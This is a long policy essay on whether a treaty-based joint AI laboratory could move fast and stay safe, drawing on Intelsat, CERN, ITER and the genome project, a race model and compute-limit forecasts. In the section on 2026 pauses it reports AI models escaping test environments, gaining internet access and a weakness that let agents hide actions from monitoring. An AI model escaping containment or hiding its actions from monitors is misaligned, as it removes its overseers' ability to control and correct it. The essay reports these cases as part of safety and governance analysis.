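These times don't show which projects were run most skillfully, because the projects differ greatly in scale. Intelsat's first satellite weighed about 40 kilograms, while ITER's vacuum vessel alone will weigh about 5,200 tonnes. The reasons each project was fast or slow are more useful to a joint laboratory than the total times.

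### Starting before the treaty was ready

The eight months between Intelsat's founding agreements and its first satellite understate how long the project took. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. According to Forethought's history of Intelsat, COMSAT had signed the contract for the first satellite before the governments signed their agreements. A fairer starting point is May 1961, when President Kennedy publicly committed the United States to such a system. The first satellite took nearly four years from then, and global coverage took eight.

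The diplomacy still took only two years, from COMSAT's creation to the agreements. The United States kept the UN and developing countries out of the talks, and the European governments negotiated as a bloc. Everyone also postponed the hardest questions by signing interim agreements and promising permanent ones. The permanent agreements took four years, from February 1969 to February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% and took management of the system away from COMSAT after a transition that lasted until 1979, so the United States had in effect given up later influence for a faster start.

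A joint laboratory could make the same bargain, but Forethought sees two obstacles. If the United States expects its lead in AI to grow, it has less reason to promise to give up influence later. Its allies also have more bargaining power than they did in 1964, because the United States depends on them for chips and chipmaking machines, so they might hold out for better terms.

Intelsat was the quickest of the four treaty bodies, but Forethought thinks that letting the telephone company AT&T build an international satellite network would probably have been faster. AT&T told its regulator in 1960 that it planned a global system, and its Telstar satellite relayed live television in July 1962, almost three years before Intelsat launched anything. But AT&T would have served mainly the profitable routes between America and Europe, and Washington gave up some speed because it wanted to reach developing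 countries before the Soviet Union did.

CERN took longer to negotiate. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a shared laboratory in December 1949, and the convention came into force nearly five years later, in September 1954. Seifert, in an informal history of the founding, credits the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi with most of the persuading. Isidor Rabi brought in American support through UNESCO. The founders considered Danish, Dutch, French and Swiss sites and quickly settled on Geneva.

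They also set up a provisional organisation in 1952, so physicists could design the accelerators while parliaments were still ratifying. CERN's second machine, the Proton Synchrotron, started up in November 1959, some months before a comparable one at Brookhaven, an American national laboratory. Of the four cases, this is the best evidence that a treaty laboratory can keep pace with its strongest rivals. Brookhaven's physicists had helped by sharing the new focusing method that both machines used, which no private AI lab is likely to do. Brookhaven then made most of the important discoveries of the early 1960s, because its physicists had more experience of running large experiments. A joint AI laboratory that got its computers first could likewise make fewer discoveries than more experienced rivals.

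### Parts from every member

ITER also started early. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) let it sign contracts and hire staff in the EU before all seven members had ratified the agreement, but the project still fell behind schedule.

When ITER's members signed the agreement to build the fusion reactor, they expected to finish it in 2016, according to Science's *Panel backs ITER fusion project’s new schedule, but balks at cost* (2016). World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) gives 2018 as the original date for "first plasma", when the reactor first holds hot, electrically charged gas. The target later moved to 2019, 2020 and 2025, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. Setting the 2025 date took hundreds of people nearly 18 months, according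 to ITER's *First plasma* (2016). Four years later the organisation admitted that it could not meet that date. ITER now plans to start research in 2034 and to use deuterium and tritium, the fuel for a power-producing reaction, from 2039.

ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) reasonably argues that the latest delay is smaller than it looks. The test planned for 2025 would have been brief and used only 1/150 of the full current, while the machine that starts in 2034 will be far more complete. Since 2016, the target date for bringing the magnets to full energy has slipped by only three years, and the date for running on the full fuel by four. This defence does not cover the delays before 2016.

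ITER's managers blame its delays on the pandemic, quality problems, components that nobody had made before and overly optimistic planning. A national project could have had all of these problems, but the way ITER obtains its parts is more specific to an international one. Members mostly contribute components instead of cash, so that each country's industry gains experience. The EU supplies 45.5% of the value and each of the others about 9%. Every member has its own purchasing agency, which is legally independent of the central organisation and runs its own tenders.

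Bernard Bigot, who became director-general in 2015, described the result in *Pull together for fusion*. The vacuum vessel is a steel ring in nine sections, and the members assigned seven to Europe and two to South Korea. The two manufacturers used different techniques and tolerances, and both had to build and test trial versions. The central organisation then had to fit their work together. Each change to a section affected other components, which led to long exchanges between the organisation, the agencies and the suppliers, and arguments about who should pay. By 2015 this had already cost tens of millions of euros.

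Europe handed two of its sections of ITER's vacuum vessel to South Korea in 2016. Europe's last section reached the site in October 2026, after 16 years of work, according to Teleborsa's *L’Europa consegna l’ultimo settore del Vacuum Vessel di ITER* (2026).

Bigot was asking for more power when he wrote this, so he had an interest in blaming weak central authority, but outside reviewers had reached a similar view. A 2013 assessment led by William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, found that ITER's leadership was weak and lacked a sense of urgency. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) reports that an Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011. It took the members about three years and a second review to begin to act.

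Politics also influenced who ran the project. The members argued over the site for 18 months. When Japan gave way to France, it received in return the right to name the first director-general, and the partners later let it name the second as well. According to the European Commission, Europe also promised to transfer work worth about 10% of the construction costs to Japan and to accept more Japanese staff than Japan's contribution would justify. The second director-general, Osamu Motojima, said that he had sometimes been unable to appoint the best-qualified people to important posts. The chairman of ITER's council replied that Motojima had the power to appoint them but had not always resisted the pressure. In either case, the same arrangement would be too damaging for a joint laboratory whose reputation depended on its first few senior hires.

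ITER has sped up recently. In July 2026 engineers lowered the sixth of the nine sections into place almost six months ahead of schedule, and the seventh followed on 25–26 November, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The 2024 schedule is cautious, so beating it is easier than meeting the earlier ones would have been. Still, the gain came once the parts had arrived and one organisation was assembling them on one site, where the crew learned from each lift how to do the next one faster.

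The LHC started about three years later than CERN had planned in 1996, even though CERN already had the tunnel and bought most of the components itself with cash from its members. The superconducting magnets were hard to make, costs overran, and in 2007 a magnet assembly from the American laboratory Fermilab failed a pressure test. Nine days after the first beam in 2008, a faulty electrical connection damaged a section of the ring and stopped the machine for over a year. The United States did worse with a national project, a larger collider in Texas that Congress cancelled in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. Treaty commitments slowed the LHC's approval, but they also made the project hard to abandon.

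### What a rival changed

The Human Genome Project is the only one of the four that a private company tried to complete faster. The project began in 1990 with a budget of about $3 billion and was due to finish in 2005. By early 1998 its laboratories had finished only a few per cent of the sequence, partly because they had planned to spend the first years mapping the genome and improving their methods.

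In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon called Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years for $200–300 million. Within days the Wellcome Trust, the British charity that funded the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, roughly doubled its grant so that the centre could sequence a third of the genome instead of a sixth. That autumn the Human Genome Project brought its final deadline forward to 2003 and promised a rougher "working draft" by the end of 2001. In March 1999 it brought the draft's deadline forward to the spring of 2000. The funders also concentrated the work in five large centres.

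The Human Genome Project's laboratories went from about a tenth of the sequence to about nine-tenths in roughly 15 months. President Clinton announced the public and private drafts together in June 2000, and the project finished in April 2003, two years ahead of its original target.

Celera was only part of the reason the project sped up. The laboratories had always planned to sequence most of the genome late in the project. Perkin-Elmer also sold both sides a much faster sequencing machine, so part of the gain would have come without competition. But better machines do not explain why the Wellcome Trust found the money within days, or why the project decided to publish a draft before the finished sequence.

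This case shows that public funders in several countries can react quickly to a private competitor, which is encouraging for a joint laboratory. But the project gained time partly by lowering the standard of its first result. This did no harm because scientists could fill the gaps later, whereas an AI laboratory that released a model before finishing its safety tests would be taking a much greater risk. The public project also put new data online within a day, and Celera used the data in its own assembly. A joint laboratory that published its methods would help its competitors in the same way.

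### How each project made decisions

Intelsat gave members votes in proportion to their use of the system. The United States started with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. On 14 kinds of important decision it also needed another 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. If members had not agreed after 60 days on certain matters, including the budget, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans could therefore delay such a decision by two months but could not block it. Members took most decisions unanimously, probably because everyone could see how a vote would end. COMSAT managed the system from day to day and hired other companies by competition to develop the technology.

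Each CERN member state has one vote, however much it pays. The council decides most questions by simple majority, though it tries to come close to unanimity, and a director-general runs the laboratory within the programme and budget the council sets. Hoos and Irgens, who lead a European network of AI laboratories and want a CERN for AI, name six reasons for CERN's success, none of which is speed. The reasons include stable funding, a single site, and a rule that each member sends one scientific and one political delegate to the council. Hoos and Irgens add that European researchers have been asking for a CERN for AI for nearly ten years, about twice as long as CERN took to get from proposal to treaty.

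Large contributors can delay a project even when each state has one vote. In June 1994, 17 of CERN's 19 members were ready to approve the LHC. Germany and Britain, two of the largest contributors, held out until December, after the host countries, France and Switzerland, had agreed to pay extra.

ITER's rules are the most restrictive. Its council normally meets twice a year. All seven members must agree to appoint a director-general, set the total budget, take out a loan, or change the staff rules, main management structure or cost sharing. On most other questions they seek consensus and vote only if that fails, with votes weighted by contribution. The director-general can hire ordinary staff, but the council appoints the senior ones. Each member's representative in management also ran a department, so a manager could have two loyalties.

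In slides for a December 2013 fusion conference, Motojima (2013) asked the council for "more authority and flexibility". Bigot accepted the job only on condition that he have full authority over the project. He formed an executive board of his managers and the heads of the seven national agencies, which met at least monthly and could settle disputes on the spot. He also asked for a reserve fund under his control, since a director who must request money for each problem has little authority. In his experience, such a fund needed to be about 20% of fabrication costs. The equivalent at an AI laboratory would be a share of the chips that the director could assign without approval.

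Each funder of the genome project decided for its own laboratories, and no council could overrule the funders. The heads of the five largest centres settled shared problems in weekly telephone calls. This worked because the laboratories could divide the genome by chromosome and needed fairly little from one another, but a large training run can't be divided that way.

### What a month's approval costs

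A slow decision matters little to a project that needs few of them. One extra month adds less than 1% to the time it takes to build something like the LHC. A frontier lab repeats a much shorter cycle of training and testing. If each cycle needs outside approval before the next one can start, then

cycles per year = 12 ÷ (months of work + months of waiting).

If a cycle takes two months of work, the laboratory can complete six a year without approvals. A one-month approval lengthens each cycle to three months and cuts the number to four. The same delay causes a larger drop when cycles are shorter, as the table shows.

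| Work per cycle | Cycles a year without approval | With a one-month approval | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 24 | 8 | 67% |
| One month | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Two months | 6 | 4 | 33% |
| Six months | 2 | 1.7 | 14% |

The loss grows over time because researchers build on earlier results. Suppose each research cycle makes training 10% more efficient. A lab that completes a cycle every two months improves efficiency by 77% in a year, while a lab that approvals limit to four cycles improves it by 46%. After two years, the lab without approvals is 3.1 times as efficient as at the start, and the one with approvals is 2.1 times as efficient.

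This laboratory could complete far more cycles a year under some of the four projects' decision rules than under others. If its council met twice a year, like ITER's, a typical request would wait three months, and the laboratory could complete 2.4 cycles. Under Intelsat's 60-day limit, it could complete three if every decision ran to the deadline. A monthly board like Bigot's would mean an average wait of two weeks and 4.8 cycles, and a weekly call like the genome project's would allow 5.7.

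The calculation is too pessimistic if researchers can do other useful work while they wait. Teams usually have several experiments under way, and only some depend on the decision. But if teams go ahead with those experiments on the assumption that approval will come, the approval soon becomes a formality.

Member states could avoid most of the loss by approving a year's programme and computing budget in advance and letting a director decide everything within them. If only one cycle in six needed a separate month-long approval, say because it was an unusually large run, the laboratory would still complete about 5.5 cycles a year. MacAskill's plan allows for something similar, because ordinary experiments would not count as major decisions. A deadline like Intelsat's, but of only a few days, would help with the founders' votes on major decisions. The laboratory's directors would also have to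 use their freedom, and governments could still withdraw the directors' power to start large runs after the first accident.

### Rivals that keep releasing

Critics of a joint laboratory can reply that none of these projects had rivals that improved as quickly as private AI labs, which release better models every few weeks. Like the bomb and the Moon landing, the Higgs boson and the genome were fixed targets, and a satellite stays useful for years after its launch. If a joint laboratory took four years to produce its first good model, as CERN did with its first accelerator, its users would long since have moved to something better.

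This is mostly right. CERN did race Brookhaven, and the genome project raced Celera, but each race had a single goal, and the public side started before its rival or at about the same time. The approval-step example suggests that a joint laboratory, which would start behind its rivals, would fall further behind each year if its members kept control of routine decisions.

Defenders of multinational projects cite Intelsat, which held a near-monopoly on international communication satellites for over a decade even though AT&T had more developed technology at the start. The Soviet Union's rival system, Intersputnik, began only in 1971 and stayed small. On this view, an international body can win without being the fastest builder if every country joins its network.

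But Intelsat also had legal protection. The American government controlled the rockets, and from 1965 it refused to launch communication satellites that competed with Intelsat. Officials also pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that it preferred satellites to new undersea cables. Western Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. Intelsat lost its dominance as other countries built their own systems and after the United States allowed competition in 1984. Its members privatised it in 2001.

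Intelsat is therefore much stronger evidence for a joint laboratory that governments protect from competition than for one that has to win customers from private labs. To protect an AI laboratory in the same way, governments would have to control access to advanced chips as they controlled access to rockets. The critics have the stronger case here, because AT&T had to pay NASA to launch Telstar, whereas the leading AI companies already have their chips.

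## Whether a slower single developer would be safer

Supporters of a monopoly developer can answer much of the evidence on speed by saying they want a slow laboratory. Developers can move faster by cutting safety work, and rivalry gives them a reason to do so. A monopoly developer has no rivals, so it can stop and check whenever a model looks dangerous without falling behind. The argument also assumes that the laboratory would actually stop and would use the time to make its models safer.

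### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models rivalry mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so every precaution slows it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

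Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, ability matters much more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to the team than letting another team win, so it gains ε × *s* × *e* ÷ μ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. With *n* evenly matched teams, that cost is ε ÷ *n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

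*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. Armstrong and colleagues also modelled the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where every team knows the capabilities of all the others. The table applies their formulas to the case where *e* = 1 and μ = 2.

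| Teams | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Knowing how capable each team is raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay in front. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the next team divided by *e*. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real researchers were closer to total ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies that now publish benchmark scores with every model are probably closer to knowing each other's capabilities.

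If enmity (*e*) falls to 0.5, the risk for two fully informed teams drops from 42% to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Merging would also reduce the number of teams.

The formulas cover only two or more teams, but a lone team would have nobody to overtake, so in this model it would choose complete safety. This is the supporters' argument in its simplest form. But a joint laboratory that competed with private labs would be an additional team. If no team knew any team's capability, including its own, adding a sixth team would raise the risk from 60% to 67%.

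A partial merger can also increase the risk slightly. When teams know only their own capability, and capability matters a great deal (*e* = 0.5 and μ = 4), the risk is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two. Only weak teams gamble in this case, and a weak team is more likely to win when it has few opponents.

### What the model assumes

A lone team's perfect safety record in the model depends on the assumption that any team can make its AI completely safe by working slowly enough. Nobody knows how to guarantee complete safety for an AI more capable than people. The model also leaves out the option of building nothing, which a developer with no rivals might sensibly choose.

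Other assumptions in the model may make rivalry look more dangerous than it is. The model assumes that every precaution slows a developer down, but a commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, argued that developers would need some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world. The model also assumes a single race whose winner decides everything. Real labs release many models, so a small accident can make all of them more careful before a large one happens.

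In the model, the teams also judge their own risks correctly and dislike each other equally. Real developers disagree about how dangerous AI is, and the one that most underestimates the danger will take the fewest precautions. That strengthens the case for a single developer, unless the overconfident one wins the monopoly.

### Stopping under competition

In 2026 leading companies paused or delayed important training while their rivals were still in business.

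| Company and month | What stopped | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | A model escaped its test environment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | A model gained limited internet access | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next flagship model | To meet a higher safety standard | At least six weeks |

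Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had moved resources to safety during the August pause. OpenAI says it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

During its September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their own restricted environments, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says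 it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two evaluators have not verified this.

Anthropic's chief executive asked for much longer delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer and that companies had to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He proposed that evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to slow down. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, in which more than 1,200 lab employees asked for the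 ability to slow down, had already appeared in July.

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, moving the initial training of its next model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to security, monitoring, safeguards and compliance, and that more than 100 others were following. Smaller-scale research continued.

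These cases disprove the strongest claim about rivalry, that a company in a race cannot stop at all. Anthropic's shares even rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although a single day's price can move for many reasons.

The length of the pauses fits the model better. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead, and the year or two that he wants would last four to eight times as long as that lead. So he asks for rules that bind everyone, and says only a law could ensure that companies comply. He still rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states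 might then build powerful AI first.

The delay is also small compared with the recent speedup in progress. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all work stopped for six weeks in a year, the other 46 weeks at double speed would still bring about 77% more progress than the previous year. METR made its estimate before the delay, so it isn't evidence of whether the delay worked.

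Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself rapidly, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that races to set a good example still encourages others to race. He also sees no explanation of how Anthropic would recognise that it could no longer build AI safely.

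### Buying a lead in order to slow down

MacAskill accepts that a developer needs a large lead before it can slow down. In the Forethought note, he argues that training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt would give the project a decisive lead. It could then slow down at the most dangerous points, and he expects even pauses of a few months to bring great benefits.

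Belfield's forecast allows a rough estimate of the lead such runs would give. If the largest runs grow about 3.7-fold a year, a competitor would need about 10 months to catch up with a run three times larger and 21 months for one ten times larger. That is close to Amodei's year or two. But the estimate covers only compute, so a competitor with better algorithms would need less time, and any time the project spent waiting would shorten its lead.

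The oversized training runs may become too expensive for governments. MacAskill forecasts a $1 trillion run by the end of the decade, so a run ten times larger would cost $10 trillion. He therefore wants the oversized runs to begin fairly soon, while governments can still afford them. He concedes that this would speed up AI development, but says he would gladly accept AGI sooner in exchange for the ability to stop and start.

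That bargain is good only if the project stops. Otherwise, the larger runs would produce dangerous models sooner and leave less time to study the earlier ones. Governments that had just spent trillions of dollars might find it hard to leave the result unused.

### Rules for stopping

A laboratory is more likely to stop if it has decided in advance who can halt the work and what evidence would let it resume. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* sets out such rules for a project run by the American government, and a treaty body could adapt many of them.

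Technical teams would report to the project's leaders every quarter, after each set increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. OpenAI's framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. The project would set its reporting thresholds well below the level that required a halt, so that its leaders had some warning.

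Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately by contacting one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member would justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams within about an hour, and a credible concern would reach the board within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision.

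Toyota uses a similar system, in which anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. A hostile employee could abuse this power, which is a greater worry for a laboratory with staff from many countries. But even twenty false alarms that each halted a two-month training run for an hour would lengthen it by less than 1.5%, not counting restart time.

The board would also have to give its approval before the main training run, before the further training that follows it, before the project's own staff use the model, and before the model gains access to more data or systems. Each time, the developers would present a safety case, an evidence-based argument that going ahead is acceptably safe, and they could continue only if a supermajority approved. *Safety Features* concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models far beyond today's, and concludes that pauses are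 probably necessary.

A central project could enforce these rules more easily, because it could apply one set of limits without fearing that a less careful company would overtake it. *Safety Features* notes that Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards in that situation. But the paper also warns that a government might accept some risk of catastrophe when test results were unclear, out of fear that a foreign rival was catching up. An international monopoly would remove that fear only if the rivals were part of it.

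### Slow by choice or by accident

These rules are meant to slow a laboratory down. Late budgets, unfilled posts and stalled votes would also slow it down, but would not necessarily make its models safer. A delay helps if it comes before a dangerous step and someone uses it to find or fix a fault.

A delay caused by late payment usually fails this test. In the earlier example, late contributions tripled the length of a training run, but the finished model would have the same faults. Safety researchers could spend the extra months studying older models, but many of their experiments need chips too. Training would speed up again when the money arrived, whether or not the researchers had answered their questions.

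Unfilled posts could make a joint laboratory safer if they were mainly in capabilities work. The British institute's record suggests that a public mission attracts safety researchers more easily than engineers who can train large models, so the laboratory might make slow progress on capabilities while its safety teams were fully staffed. But safety also needs good engineers. Anthropic could move people from capabilities work to security and monitoring because it already employed them, whereas a laboratory with hundreds of vacancies would have few people to move.

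The effect of a stalled vote depends on what happens in the meantime. Under the rules in *Safety Features*, a divided board cannot advance a model to the next stage, so deadlock works as a pause. Deadlock would also block releases under MacAskill's draft treaty, which requires two-thirds of the votes to deploy a model.

The draft is weaker on training. It requires the project to follow a responsible scaling policy (rules that tie more powerful models to stronger safeguards), which members must approve by a two-thirds vote. If they could not agree on one, the United States could approve ordinary training decisions alone without that restraint, leaving the laboratory free to go faster. The treaty could prevent this by forbidding large training runs until members adopt a policy.

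MacAskill also warns that bureaucracy could cause incompetence that leads to an AI takeover. Slow committees can delay a security fix as easily as a training run. Unplanned delays would still postpone any disaster, and researchers outside the laboratory could use the time, provided no one built a forbidden model meanwhile. But a deliberate pause would be much better, because people could choose when it starts and ends.

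### Dangerous whoever builds it

One can accept that rivalry makes developers careless and still object to a joint laboratory. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, it will be as dangerous in a treaty body's data centre as in a company's. Guards and secrecy protect a model from theft, but they may not prevent it from harming people.

This makes it hard to justify a compute limit that exempts MAGIC. Other countries have no good reason to accept the limit if training above it is clearly harmless, and training that might be catastrophic elsewhere might also be catastrophic at MAGIC. Governments may also find it easier to accept a rule without exceptions than one that gives the most powerful technology to an institution they do not fully control.

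Scher and colleagues take this approach in their proposed treaty, which does not include a joint laboratory. They open by citing the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques.

Supporters reply that the danger depends on how developers build a system as well as on how capable it is. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI carries no fixed probability of disaster and that careful training, testing and inspection can change the risk. On this view, MAGIC's exemption lets it learn in small steps, proving each model safe before building a stronger one.

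Suppose that, in the race model, the best known precautions could achieve a safety level of only 0.7. A lone developer that used all of them would still face a 30% risk of disaster. That is lower than the 50% risk for two rivals when μ was 1, but no sensible government would accept it. The developer could reduce the risk further only by waiting for research to raise that safety level. *Safety Features* cites Anthropic's admission that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible, so nobody can say how long that would take.

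A monopoly developer that obeyed strict stopping rules might spend years without training a stronger model. A ban combined with grants for safety research could achieve much the same, except for the safety work that Irving thinks needs a frontier model. Unlike an inspection agency, the laboratory would also have a conflict of interest, because its budget, jobs and prestige would depend on building models. *Safety Features* warns that such incentives favour the people who are least cautious about the risks.

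## How long a slow monopoly could stay ahead

A monopoly developer that pauses for safety can wait only until somebody else builds the model it is holding back. If private frontier work were banned, the competition would come from states that never signed the treaty, secret projects inside member countries, and people improving models released before the ban. Most of these rivals would have far less compute than today's leading companies, so the laboratory could move more slowly than a company does, although the compute needed to build a given model falls every year.

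### How a compute limit wears out

A limit on training compute works because a very large run needs more chips than anyone can easily hide. If an Nvidia H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, about 40% of its maximum, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 320,000 H100s for three months. Over the same period, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 32,000, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 320.

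Algorithmic progress erodes this protection. The term covers better training methods and, in most estimates, better data, which let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, an outsider with 1/*R* of the compute that the laboratory used could match its model after

years = log *R* ÷ log *g*.

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, the limit in Forethought's draft treaty. It would take 10²⁶ FLOP after 2.1 years if the compute required fell threefold each year, or after 1.3 years if it fell sixfold each year.

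Writers on treaties have often assumed the threefold rate, including in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). That rate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of tenfold in a newsletter, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

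| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP to become 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, pre-training only | 3 times | 1.5–64 | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 1–50 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | 2–50 | 1 year |
| MIRI's overall guess for catch-up | 20 times | 2–200 | 9 months |
| MIRI's highest headline figure for catch-up | 60 times | – | 7 months |

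None of these numbers is well established. The sixfold estimate depends on how ability rose with compute in only 12 models from Meta's Llama series, and results differed greatly across the three Llama generations. The Epoch newsletter says the evidence "looks pretty shoddy" but that it is hard to believe so many methods would point to rapid progress by coincidence.

MIRI's figures measure how soon after one developer reaches a level of ability another can reach it with less compute, which is what matters most for breakout. Followers can move faster than leaders because they know the goal is possible and can learn from the leader's models. For each score on a set of benchmarks, the analysis drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute. The lines showed efficiency gains of between twofold and 30,000-fold a year, which explains the wide range.

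In the discussion of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, the full version of the post, a critic objected that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks. Newer models also use more compute to answer a question, which the training figures don't include. But the critic agreed that threefold was too low. The critic and the author then each forecast how much the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall in a year. The critic's forecast implied about a 13-fold fall, and the author's a 20-fold fall.

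The gap between American and Chinese companies provides a rough check on the rate of catch-up progress. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of only seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. If having a tenth of the compute puts a company seven months behind, and everyone's training runs grow 3.7-fold a year as Belfield expects, catch-up progress must be about 14-fold a year, close to the 16-fold median in MIRI's analysis. The comparison mixes total spending with training and ignores the companies that produce China's best models, so it supports a rate well above threefold a year more strongly than any exact number.

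### What outsiders would start with

Nobody can take back a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers, so a ban would begin with the public holding models only slightly behind the best. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The lag may be almost twice as long on private tests, which developers can't prepare for, according to *How far behind are open models*.

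Open models trail the frontier in hacking skills by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The same page reports that the best open model in that field, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the frontier within a year.

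Users can improve these models without a large training run. Epoch AI's newsletter cites a 2023 estimate that a single technique applied after pre-training usually improves a model as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute would. A limit on the size of new runs would not cover most of this work.

Followers have also relied on the leaders' products through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (fragments of text) from Anthropic's Claude, whereas researchers needed only about 4 billion to distil DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models. Its author guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but does not close it.

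A monopoly developer that kept its models to itself would cut off this supply. Forethought's plan would leave it partly open, because countries that obeyed the rules could buy cheap, restricted access. Even secrecy would not hide that something works, and knowing that can help others catch up. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months of its release despite limited public information. Several labs built their own "reasoning" models within months of OpenAI releasing its first, o1.

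### Whether a ban would slow the pace

These estimates come from years when companies bought more chips every year and researchers published much of their work. A ban that stopped both might slow algorithmic progress considerably.

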